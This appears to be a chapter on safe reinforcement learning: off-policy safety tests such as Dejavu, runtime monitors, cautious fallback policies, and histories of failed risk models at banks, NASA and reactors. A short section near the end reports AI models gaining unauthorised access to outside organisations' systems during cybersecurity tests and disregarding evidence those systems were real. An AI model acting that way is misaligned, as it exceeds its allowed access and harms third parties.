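A company that already runs a safe policy can use its records from the real system to test a new policy before deploying it. The test doesn't estimate transition probabilities, so it doesn't depend on the true model lying inside an uncertainty set. It works well for costs that arise on many ordinary runs, but confirming that the risk of a catastrophe is below one in a million takes millions of runs.

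### Judging a new policy by an old policy's records

Suppose the delivery robot's current policy, the *incumbent*, picks the short route at random on 10% of trips. The company is considering a *candidate* policy that would pick it on 11%. To get the probability of a particular run, we multiply the policy's probability of each action by the true model's probability of each resulting state. Both policies run in the same building, so if we divide the candidate's product by the incumbent's, the state probabilities cancel. The result is the *importance weight* of the run:

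w = product over all steps of (candidate's probability of the action) / (incumbent's probability of the action).

Each short trip multiplies a run's weight by 1.1, and each long trip multiplies it by 0.989. If the company multiplies the cost of every recorded run by its weight and averages the results, it gets an unbiased estimate of the candidate's expected cost without needing to know the hazard at the stairwell.

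Although the weights average 1, their spread grows exponentially with the number of steps, which makes the estimate noisy. For a shift of 100 trips, the mean square of the weight is 1.12 for this candidate, but about 38,000 for one that takes the short route on 20% of trips. In the second case, a few shifts with enormous weights dominate the average, so over long runs the method is only useful for evaluating small changes of policy.

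*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) turned this into a safety test. The user sets the lowest acceptable return and a limit δ on the probability of wrongly accepting a policy. The algorithm searches for a good candidate using a fifth of the records and tests it once on the rest. If it searched and tested on the same records, it would tend to pick policies that look good by luck. In a simulated task where a car must rock its way out of a valley, the strictest version of the test needed 900 runs to approve an improvement, or 400 with a more careful search. Versions that rely on statistical approximations needed as few as 50. The algorithm wrongly accepted a policy less than 0.6% of the time, although the user had allowed 5%.

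The limit δ on the probability of accepting a bad policy applies to each round of testing. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (ICML 2015) stated that the probability of accepting any bad policy over k rounds is at most 2δ, but Thomas (2017) corrected this to kδ in the paper's errata. With δ = 5%, the corrected bound reaches 100% after 20 rounds and no longer guarantees anything.

Another problem is that the estimate is too low when the candidate does things the incumbent never did, because the records contain no such runs to reweight. This is harmless for a return, since the test then errs towards rejecting the candidate, but it is dangerous for a cost. If the incumbent never goes past the stairwell, the estimated cost of falls is zero for every candidate, including one that always takes the short route.

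*Seldonian algorithms* extend the test from returns to any measure of harm the user can compute from a run. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019, *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*) designed them to return "no solution found" if no candidate passes, and tested one on simulated insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes, where the harm was low blood sugar. In 200 trials, the algorithm never returned a dosing policy that made low blood sugar more common, and it could improve on the initial policy with one to five months of data. A standard algorithm often made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward included a penalty for it. The constraint compared the new policy with the initial one, so if the initial policy already carried some risk, the new one may too.

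### A test for an unlimited series of deployments

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, introduce Dejavu, a method that limits the probability of ever deploying an unsafe policy, however many times a company replaces its policy. They call a policy safe if its expected discounted cost in the real system is at most a given limit. A simulator produces the candidate policies, and Dejavu tests each one using only data recorded while the currently deployed policy was running.

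For each recorded run, Dejavu computes

X = Σ γᵗ · min(w_t, w_max) · c_t, summed over the steps t of the run,

where c_t is the cost at step t and w_t is the importance weight of the actions up to that step. Later actions can't change a cost that has already occurred, so leaving them out reduces the noise. The cap w_max gives X a largest possible value, which the test requires. If the real run continues after the records stop, Dejavu adds the largest discounted cost that could still follow.

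The test works like a series of bets. Let Y be X divided by its largest possible value, and let m be the cost limit on the same scale. A gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets on each run that Y will be below m. After each run, the capital is multiplied by

1 + λ(m − Y),

where the stake λ may depend on earlier runs but not on the next one. If the candidate's expected cost is at or above the limit, the capital doesn't grow on average, whatever the gambler's stakes. *Ville's inequality* then says that the capital ever reaches 1/α with a probability of at most α. The pessimistic agent relied on the same argument to keep the true model on its shortlist.

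Suppose X can be at most 100, the limit is 10, and λ is 0.5. A run with a weighted cost of 4 multiplies the capital by 1.03, and one with a cost of 60 multiplies it by 0.75. If every run costs 4, the capital passes 20 after 102 runs, and the company can deploy the candidate with at most a 5% risk of error. The company can check the capital after every run and stop as soon as the capital reaches 20. Checking an ordinary confidence interval this often would give an unsafe candidate many chances to pass by luck.

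Dejavu divides a fixed error budget across a series of tests. Tests against the kth incumbent get 1/(k(k + 1)) of the budget, so the shares are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which add up to 1. By itself, this schedule would leave only 1/420 of the budget for the twentieth incumbent, and a smaller share makes a test stricter, so it needs more data. Dejavu therefore passes the allowance of a successful test on to the next incumbent. This is valid because every policy deployed before the first unsafe one was safe, so approving those policies was not an error and used up none of the budget. In an unbroken series of successes, each test's allowance approaches about 65% of the whole budget.

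If a candidate fails, the company keeps the incumbent and reuses its records to test the next candidate. Because several tests may use the same records, Dejavu sets the allowances for all the tests before collecting any records. It also stops testing candidates early if they are unlikely to pass with the remaining data.

Under the theorem, the probability that any deployed policy ever exceeds the cost limit is at most the error budget plus the probability that the initial policy was unsafe. The theorem doesn't assume anything about the simulator's accuracy. A bad simulator wastes data by producing candidates that fail, but it doesn't raise this bound. The theorem assumes that costs are bounded, that the company develops each candidate without using the current incumbent's records, and that the recorded runs are independent and come from the same unchanging system. The cumulative weights must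 also never exceed the cap.

If a weight exceeds the cap, capping it makes the candidate look less costly than it is. Some well-known learning algorithms instead cap the weight of each step separately, often at 1. Tangri and Calliess show that this would be much worse for a safety test, because the candidate's estimated cost could then never exceed the incumbent policy's expected cost, even if the candidate were very dangerous.

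### Three benchmarks with optimistic simulators

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three tasks. A two-legged runner must stay below a speed limit, a small robot must reach its goals without entering hazard zones, and an agent must cross a frozen lake while avoiding icy tiles. The "real" systems were also simulations, but with differences that made the training simulators too optimistic. For example, the real runner's motors were 10% to 30% stronger, so it broke the speed limit more easily. On the real lake, a move succeeded only 30% to 40% of the time, compared with 50% in training.

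The comparison covered four methods, with 20 runs of each on every task. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) learns directly in the real system, while SPiDR trains in simulators and penalizes disagreement among them. For high-confidence policy improvement, the comparison used the strict version of the test.

| Method | Safety of deployed policies | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | Often above the cost limit | Highest |
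| Dejavu | Within its promised error rate | Highest of the three safe methods |
| SPiDR | Safe | Lower than Dejavu |
| High-confidence policy improvement | Safe | Hardly improved |

SPiDR used no real data in these runs, but Tangri and Calliess had first tuned its penalty for each task by trying several values in the real systems. Dejavu didn't need this tuning, but it used close to 10 million steps in the real system on each of two tasks and about 800,000 on the lake task.

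Dejavu's guaranteed error rate was 10%, of which 2.5 percentage points covered the initial policy. Twenty runs per task are too few to verify a rate this low, because even if none of them had ever deployed an unsafe policy, the 95% upper limit on the error rate would be 14%.

The assumption about the cap also did not hold exactly. The average weight after capping should be 1, but it was 0.98 on the lake, 0.92 in the goal task and 0.80 for the runner. If the missing weight is unrelated to cost, the runner's test understates costs by about a fifth, so a candidate with a true cost of 6 would have an estimated cost of 4.8 and might pass under the limit of 5. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly cover these experiments, although the deployed policies turned out to be safe. A company could detect this problem by calculating the average weight from its own records.

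### How much data a rare catastrophe requires

Tangri and Calliess prove that the expected number of runs before a candidate passes is at least

2 ln(1/α) · max( (1 + σ²/s²)/κ, Γ/s ).

Here s is the slack, the amount by which the expected weighted cost is below the limit. The variance of the weighted cost is σ², and Γ is the largest possible weighted cost minus the limit. The factor κ is close to 1 when the limit is small compared with the largest possible weighted cost.

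For the runner, the weighted cost can be at most about 272, and the limit is 5. A candidate with an average cost of 3 needs at least about 800 runs to pass at the 5% level, which is feasible because the experiment allowed up to 1,024 new runs per test.

Suppose the delivery robot's undiscounted cost is 1 if it falls during a shift and 0 otherwise, so the expected cost is the probability of a fall. To make the test as easy as possible, suppose also that the candidate behaves almost exactly like the incumbent, so all the weights are close to 1.

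| Limit on the probability of a fall per shift | Candidate's true probability | Expected number of shifts needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0 | 6,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0 | 6 million |
| 1 in a million | 0.5 in a million | 12 million |
| 1 in a million | 0.9 in a million | 540 million |

A company with 100 robots, each working 250 shifts a year, would need 240 years to record six million shifts. An ordinary 95% limit requires half as many trials, three million without a failure. Dejavu needs twice that number because it never stakes more than half of what the gambler could lose. A better betting scheme could remove this factor of two, but could not reduce the number of shifts much further.

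Assigning a higher cost to the fall doesn't shorten the test. If a fall costs 10,000 and the limit on expected cost is 10, the test again needs at least 6,000 shifts, because that limit keeps the probability of a fall to at most one in 1,000. The costs affect the length of the test only through the ratio of the largest possible cost to the slack.

The company needs more recorded trips when the candidate takes the dangerous action more often than the incumbent. Suppose each trip is a separate run, the incumbent takes the short route on 1% of trips, and the candidate always takes it. Each recorded short trip then has a weight of 100, and testing the candidate against a limit of one in a million per trip requires at least 600 million trips. About six million of those go past the stairwell, so reweighting still depends on the company having extensive experience there.

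Even when a candidate passes, the guarantee limits only its expected cost, so a budget of 10 would still allow the robot to take the short route on every trip. The guarantee also assumes that the system doesn't change. Tangri and Calliess leave changing systems, and those that run without resets, to future work.

### Monitors that check the model during operation

A system can change after any test, so engineers also check the model while the system is running. They may have a formal proof that a controller is safe as long as the system moves in a way the model allows. *ModelPlex* describes how to derive *runtime monitors* from such a proof. One monitor checks that the proof covers the controller's next action, and another checks that the model allows the system's actual motion. If a check fails, a fail-safe action takes over.

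For example, the proof might assume that the delivery robot slows down by at least 2 metres per second every second when it brakes. If it slows down by only 1.5, the monitor detects the mismatch, and the robot can stop before it nears the stairs. But unless certain extra conditions hold, the monitor detects mismatches only when it takes measurements, so the fail-safe action reduces the risk without guaranteeing safety.

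*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) combined monitors with a learning agent. While observations fit the model, the agent may try any action the proof allows. After a mismatch, it stops pursuing efficiency and tries to learn how to return to the states the model describes.

In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Fulton and Platzer (2019) start with several models, each with its own safety proof. The agent may only take actions that are safe under every model it has not yet ruled out. When an observed motion contradicts a model, the agent discards that model, which usually leaves it more actions to choose from. It can also choose safe actions that are likely to rule out a model sooner.

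This method was tested on a simulated cruise control in which an unknown factor multiplied the car's acceleration. The agent had no crashes in 1,000 training episodes, compared with 204 for the 2018 method, and it also earned more reward. However, the safety theorem requires one of the initial models to be accurate, and the experiment was set up to satisfy this condition.

The published algorithm has a gap when the condition fails. It counts an action as safe if all the remaining models allow it. If observations contradict every model, none remain, so every action trivially counts as safe and the agent loses all its restrictions. An engineer can easily add a fail-safe action for that case, but the theorem doesn't establish which action would be safe in a system that none of the models describe.

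These monitors work quickly because their models describe which motions are possible, so observing one motion that a model rules out is enough to refute it. A model that gives the stairwell a hazard of one in 100,000 is much harder to refute, because it allows both a safe trip and a fall. Only a fall can directly refute a model's assumption that falls are impossible.

### Learning online with a cautious policy in reserve

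*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, a method that lets an agent learn in the real system but switches to a cautious policy when the agent might exceed its cost budget. The cautious policy comes from a simulator or old records, and its expected cost must stay within budget under every model the agent initially considers plausible.

Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the remaining cost if the agent takes this action and the cautious policy then takes over. For example, if the budget is 10 and the cost so far is 6, the agent can go ahead when the estimate is 3, but the cautious policy acts instead when the estimate is 4.5. The estimate includes a penalty for uncertainty, which SOOPER measures by how much several neural networks disagree about the next state.

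Between episodes in the real system, SOOPER trains the agent in a model learned from all the data so far. Each simulated run stops where the cautious policy would take over, and the agent receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would earn from there. The agent therefore learns to avoid handovers when it can earn more by itself. SOOPER also rewards the agent for visiting states where the model is uncertain. As the uncertainty shrinks, the agent needs fewer handovers. Wendl and colleagues prove that the average shortfall in reward relative to the best safe policy tends to zero.

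In five simulated tasks, the cautious policies came from simulators with the wrong dynamics. SOOPER stayed within budget throughout learning in all five and performed at least as well as the other methods that did so. Wendl and colleagues then trained a remote-controlled race car to drive around three obstacles to a target. Over five training runs, SOOPER roughly doubled the cautious policy's reward while keeping the measured cost within budget.

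The safety theorem again limits expected cost, and it requires the true dynamics to stay inside the set of plausible models throughout learning. It also assumes Gaussian noise, which excludes a sudden fall that happens once in 100,000 trips. Like SPiDR's penalty, the uncertainty penalty doesn't account for a danger that none of the models predicts, such as a fall that isn't in the records.

### How quickly data can reveal a hazard

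To see whether a better monitor could notice that the stairwell is dangerous before the robot falls, suppose two buildings are identical except for the hazard of a short trip, which is h in one and h + δ in the other. If the same robot runs in both with shared randomness, as in the earlier bound on excess cost, the probability that the two records differ after n trips is at most nδ.

For any policy and any statistical method, the probability that a monitor based on these records raises an alarm is therefore at most nδ higher in the dangerous building than in the safe one. Detecting the danger with 95% probability while keeping the false-alarm rate at 5% requires nδ to be at least 0.9, which means at least 900 trips when δ = 0.001. After 100 trips with the same δ and false-alarm rate, the monitor detects the danger with a probability of at most 15%.

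The records differ only if the robot falls in one of the buildings, so a monitor that relies on this difference can't warn the company before the first fall.

The robot also cannot rule out a dangerous model by experience without running the risk that model predicts. To reject a hazard of one in 1,000 per trip with 95% confidence, it must make about 3,000 trips past the stairwell without falling. But if the hazard is one in 1,000, the robot has a 95% chance of falling during those trips. Greater confidence requires more trips, which increases the chance of a fall if the dangerous model is correct.

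Telling the two buildings apart takes about 1/δ trips only when the smaller hazard is close to zero. If the hazards are 1% and 1.1%, their difference is also 0.001, but robots fall in both buildings. A company that replaces every broken robot would need about 110,000 trips to tell the buildings apart with a 5% risk of each kind of error.

To get around this limit, the company needs evidence other than falls. The loose wheel in the earlier example slips on 22% of trips instead of 20%. A monitor can detect this difference in about 4,500 trips, again with a 5% risk of each type of error. Those trips are harmless on the long route. On the short route, where the loose wheel raises the risk of a fall to one in 100 per trip, the robot would fall after 100 trips on average, long before the monitor had enough data.

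The company can also test the two stairwell sensors by running both on the long route, where a joint failure does no harm. If they fail together once in 100,000 trips, the company has a 95% chance of seeing at least one joint failure in about 300,000 trips. A fleet of 100 robots makes that many trips in about six weeks. But sunlight at a low angle causes the joint failures, so the test works only if the sun shines into the long route's corridor as it does at the top of the stairs.

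## Records of deployed systems whose risk models were wrong

Some systems have run long enough for us to compare their operators' risk estimates with what happened. During the 2007–2008 financial crisis, five large American banks broke their daily loss limits three to ten times as often as their models predicted. NASA lost two Space Shuttles in 135 flights, although its managers had once put the risk at one in 100,000 per flight. In both cases, the failures came from conditions the operators had rarely or never experienced.

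### Daily loss limits at five American banks

*Value at risk* (VaR) is the loss a portfolio should exceed with only a stated probability. If a bank's one-day VaR at 99% confidence is 100 million francs, the bank expects to lose more than that on one trading day in a hundred, or two or three days a year. A bank that caps its traders' 99% VaR imposes a chance constraint on each day's loss, with a risk level of 1%. Banks and regulators have long counted the days when losses exceed VaR, which they call *exceptions*, so the models can be checked against that record.

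O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, compared five banks' VaR with their daily trading results from the early 2000s through the crisis, which they date from June 2007. If the models had been right, both columns would show about 1%.

| Bank | Days with an exception, before the crisis | Days with an exception, during the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 4.0% |
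| 2 | 0% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.4% |
| 4 | 0% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 0% | 2.7% |

The banks' value-at-risk (VaR) models overestimated risk before the crisis and underestimated it once the crisis began. Before the crisis, the average VaR was roughly twice the loss that the banks exceeded on 1% of days, partly because trading results include fees and interest, which VaR leaves out.

Over the whole period, the exception rate at four of the five banks did not differ significantly from 1%. An auditor who looked only at the long-run average would have passed those four banks, even though nearly all the exceptions came during the crisis. The robot's planner had the same flaw because it averaged over wet and dry days.

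A VaR limit also does not cap losses beyond it. On bank 2's worst day, its loss exceeded its VaR by about 38 times its average VaR for the crisis period.

### Why the loss limits failed

Three of the five banks calculated VaR by applying past market movements to their current portfolios. All five used records going back between one and five years, so in the summer of 2007 their data came mostly from calm days. The banks' daily gains and losses became much larger almost at once, but VaR took months to reflect the change.

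O'Brien and Szerszen also calculated what VaR would have been under a GARCH model, which re-estimates volatility daily from the latest gains and losses. With Gaussian noise, this model had exceptions on 0.7% to 1.1% of days before the crisis and 2.4% to 3.4% during it, with little clustering. Slow updating therefore explains much of the banks' failure, but even the faster model had two to three times its target rate of exceptions during the crisis. O'Brien and Szerszen point to sudden jumps, which recent volatility does not predict.

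A GARCH model with a heavier tail, based on extreme-value theory, had fewer exceptions than the Gaussian version at banks 1, 3 and 5, but more at banks 2 and 4, which had the most extreme losses.

In its annual filing, the Swiss bank UBS reported 29 exceptions in 2007, its first since 1998. Its model had gone about 2,000 trading days without an exception from 1999 to 2006, when a correct 99% VaR would have produced about 20. The chance of a correct model producing none is about one in 500 million, so the model was clearly wrong well before the crisis, but it was overestimating risk, which worried nobody. UBS had 50 more exceptions in 2008.

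UBS's average one-day VaR fell from 173 million francs in 2006 to 165 million in 2007, while its ten-day VaR, which was calculated separately, rose from 429 million to 535 million. The model used five years of market data, from a period when the American mortgage market had been what the bank called "deep and liquid". According to the filing, neither the traders nor the risk controllers foresaw that default rates would be so extreme or that the usual correlations between assets would break down. Losses exceeded even those projected by stress tests based on historical market movements.

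UBS also admitted that human judgement had missed the "deep tail risk" in its portfolio. By its own estimate, it held about $42.5 billion of sub-prime mortgage exposure at the end of 2006. A year later, most of its sub-prime mortgage-backed securities still had the highest credit rating. The Swiss banking regulator, SFBC (2008), likewise found that major risks had gone unrecognised until the crisis unfolded.

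UBS's internal review called its investment bank's dependence on VaR "inappropriate", according to *UBS report lists failures in risk management* in the trade magazine Risk. Two of the teams trading mortgage products had asked for higher risk limits in 2007, while the bank's own analysts were warning about sub-prime loans. This suggests how a loss limit can make a modelling error worse. Traders who maximise profit within a VaR limit have a reason to buy whatever the model wrongly considers safe, just as a planner that underestimates the hazard sends the robot past the stairwell on every trip.

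*Exceptions to the rule*, also in Risk, concludes from the crisis that exceptions cannot predict bank failure or distress, so even a correct count would not have identified the banks about to collapse.

### The Space Shuttle

When the Shuttle began flying in 1981, managers put the chance of losing a craft and its crew at one in 100,000 per flight, and engineers put it closer to one in 100. *Re-assessing Risk Assessment* (Westgard, 2011) quotes these figures from a newspaper report on a later NASA study. By the end of the programme in 2011, NASA had lost *Challenger* and *Columbia* in 135 flights, or one flight in 68.

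The chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been about one in a million under the managers' estimate and 39% under the engineers'. Two accidents are enough to reject the managers' figure, though too few to measure the risk precisely.

Of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, 121 had failed, or about one in 24. NASA officials objected that those rockets were unmanned. They were treating the Shuttle as a different kind of system, for which they had hardly any data.

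The physical causes had also appeared before the accidents. *Challenger* broke up in January 1986 after a rubber booster seal failed on a cold morning. Hot gas had damaged such seals on earlier flights. *Columbia* broke up on re-entry in 2003 because a piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing at launch. Foam had come loose many times before without destroying a Shuttle. Each safe return made the damage seem tolerable, though it might have shown only that such damage was not always fatal.

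The later NASA study estimated that the risk had been one in nine on each of the first nine flights and one in ten on each of the next 16, the last of which was *Challenger*'s. *Shuttle Risk Progression* explains that NASA took its current risk model, which drew on 30 years of flights, and calculated backwards to the first flight, so these figures are model estimates rather than observed frequencies. The analysts already knew which parts had failed, so the study is much stronger as an explanation of the accidents than as evidence that anyone could have calculated one in nine in 1981.

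Still, the early flights do not contradict the study. NASA flew the shuttle 24 times before it lost *Challenger*, and if the study is right, the chance of 24 safe flights was about 7%. By the formula for trials without a failure, 24 successes rule out only risks above about 12% per flight. A manager may have seen them as support for a risk of one in 100,000 per flight, but they were hardly any evidence for it.

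By 2005, NASA had a rough new estimate of one in 100 for the risk of losing a shuttle on each flight. The New York Times (2005) compared this with the actual record of two losses in 113 flights. A spokesman said the estimated risk had risen because the agency now understood the shuttle better. The remaining 22 flights all returned safely, which had an 80% probability if the risk was one in 100.

### Reactor core damage and the problem of counting

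Nuclear engineers estimate the probability that a reactor's core melts by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves, power supplies and operators. The *Reactor Safety Study*, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, gave a figure of about one in 20,000 per reactor-year. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so at that rate we would expect one core melt.

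The observed number depends on what we count. Cores melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, at Chernobyl in 1986, and in three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. The last column gives the probability of at least the observed number of events if the estimate of one in 20,000 is correct and the events are independent.

| What counts | Expected | Observed | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents, worldwide | 1 | 3 | 8% |
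| Melted cores, worldwide | 1 | 5 | 0.4% |
| Accidents, United States only | about 0.25 | 1 | 22% |

A defender of the estimate can argue for the last row, because the study analysed two American plants and Chernobyl was a very different design. A critic can argue for the middle row, or go further and add the partial melting of fuel in smaller reactors in the 1960s, such as Fermi 1 near Detroit and Lucens in Switzerland. Depending on the choice, the same history either fits the estimate or makes it look several times too low.

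The 0.4% is misleading because the three meltdowns at Fukushima had a common cause. An earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and the tsunami then flooded most of the backup generators. As with the delivery robot's two sensors, multiplying the generators' separate failure rates would have made such a loss of power look extremely unlikely.

The worldwide record is moderate evidence that core melts are more common than one in 20,000 per reactor-year, and strong evidence that they do not happen independently. It can't give a precise correction to that estimate. A review for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had already concluded in 1978 that the *Reactor Safety Study* greatly understated its uncertainty.

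### Driving, where the exposure is large

Cars travel so far that operators can measure the risk of some kinds of harm directly, without a model. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In 2016 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated that a fleet of automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. With 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, this would take about 12.5 years.

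This is the same limit for trials without a failure, with each mile counted as a trial. Measuring the death rate requires far more driving than showing that it is below a given value. An estimate accurate to within 20% needs about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the death rate of human drivers.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reported that its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver up to September 2025. By the company's own comparison, they had roughly 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. Human drivers have such crashes often enough that a difference this large over that distance is unlikely to be due to chance.

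Deaths are much harder to judge. At RAND's death rate for human drivers, 127 million miles would bring about 1.4 deaths on average, with a 25% chance of none. Even no deaths over that distance would therefore not have shown that the cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers do.

The number of fatal crashes involving a Waymo car was not zero. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped vehicles, one of them an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. A count of only the crashes where the Waymo was at fault would exclude this one.

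Fewer serious injuries are a good reason to expect fewer deaths, since most dangerous situations on the road can lead to either. This assumes that driverless cars have no rare failure of their own that is unusually likely to kill. Human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately, but cars in a fleet share software, so one faulty update could affect thousands of them on the same day. The usual calculation treats miles as independent and may therefore be too optimistic. The record of 127 million miles is also an average over many software versions, so it applies to the newest one only if the updates have not made the cars worse.

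### A test environment that was not isolated

In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Nobody had estimated the probability of harm, so the number of incidents can't be compared with a prediction. The tests depended on isolation to be harmless, and they were not isolated. Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened in a properly isolated environment, but it also faulted the models for tending to disregard evidence that the systems were real. Six of the seven test runs involved came from a set of roughly 141,000 transcripts, so an average over the whole set would hardly have shown the problem.

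### Models that held

Most of these cases are well known because something went wrong, which makes them a biased sample. Suppose 1,000 operators each correctly state a lifetime disaster risk of one in 1,000. On average, one of them will have a disaster. If investigators write only about that one, its risk model will look far too optimistic even though it was correct. This bias could affect the Shuttle and Fukushima cases. It is a weaker objection to the Shuttle managers' estimate of one in 100,000 per flight, because the selection effect would have to be enormous to explain two losses in 135 flights.

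The bank study is better evidence, because it covers quiet years as well as bad ones and includes banks whose models did comparatively well. It also shows that models can overstate risk as well as understate it. In a later version, *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk*, O'Brien and Szerszeń (2017) extend the study past the crisis and find that the banks' VaR became too cautious again afterwards. Tran and Tran, in *Value-at-risk and the global financial crisis*, report the same excess caution before and after the crisis at seven large international banks. During the crisis, some of those banks had too many exceptions, while others still overstated their risk.

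Some models passed even in hard conditions. *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season* reports that Goldman Sachs had five exceptions at the 95% level in the third quarter of 2007. About three are normal in a quarter at that level, so its count could easily be chance. In the same quarter, UBS had 16 exceptions at the 99% level and Credit Suisse had seven, when each would have expected fewer than one with a correct model. UBS later had four exceptions in 2021, according to *UBS incurred a VAR breach in Q4*, which is close to the expected two or three. Swiss rules raise a bank's capital requirements after a fifth exception within 12 months, which gives banks a reason to make their risk estimates cautious.

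The theorems about robust constrained MDPs all assume that the true model is one the planner allowed for. These records give some idea of how often people are wrong about this, but the sample is too small and too biased to estimate the probability that an uncertainty set misses the true model. None of the systems tests the theorems themselves. NASA's managers did not derive their figure from an uncertainty set, and no reactor operator follows a policy that an algorithm chose to maximise return within a budget. The banks come closest, since their traders seek profit within a daily risk limit, but they calculated VaR from a single model rather than guarding against a set of models.
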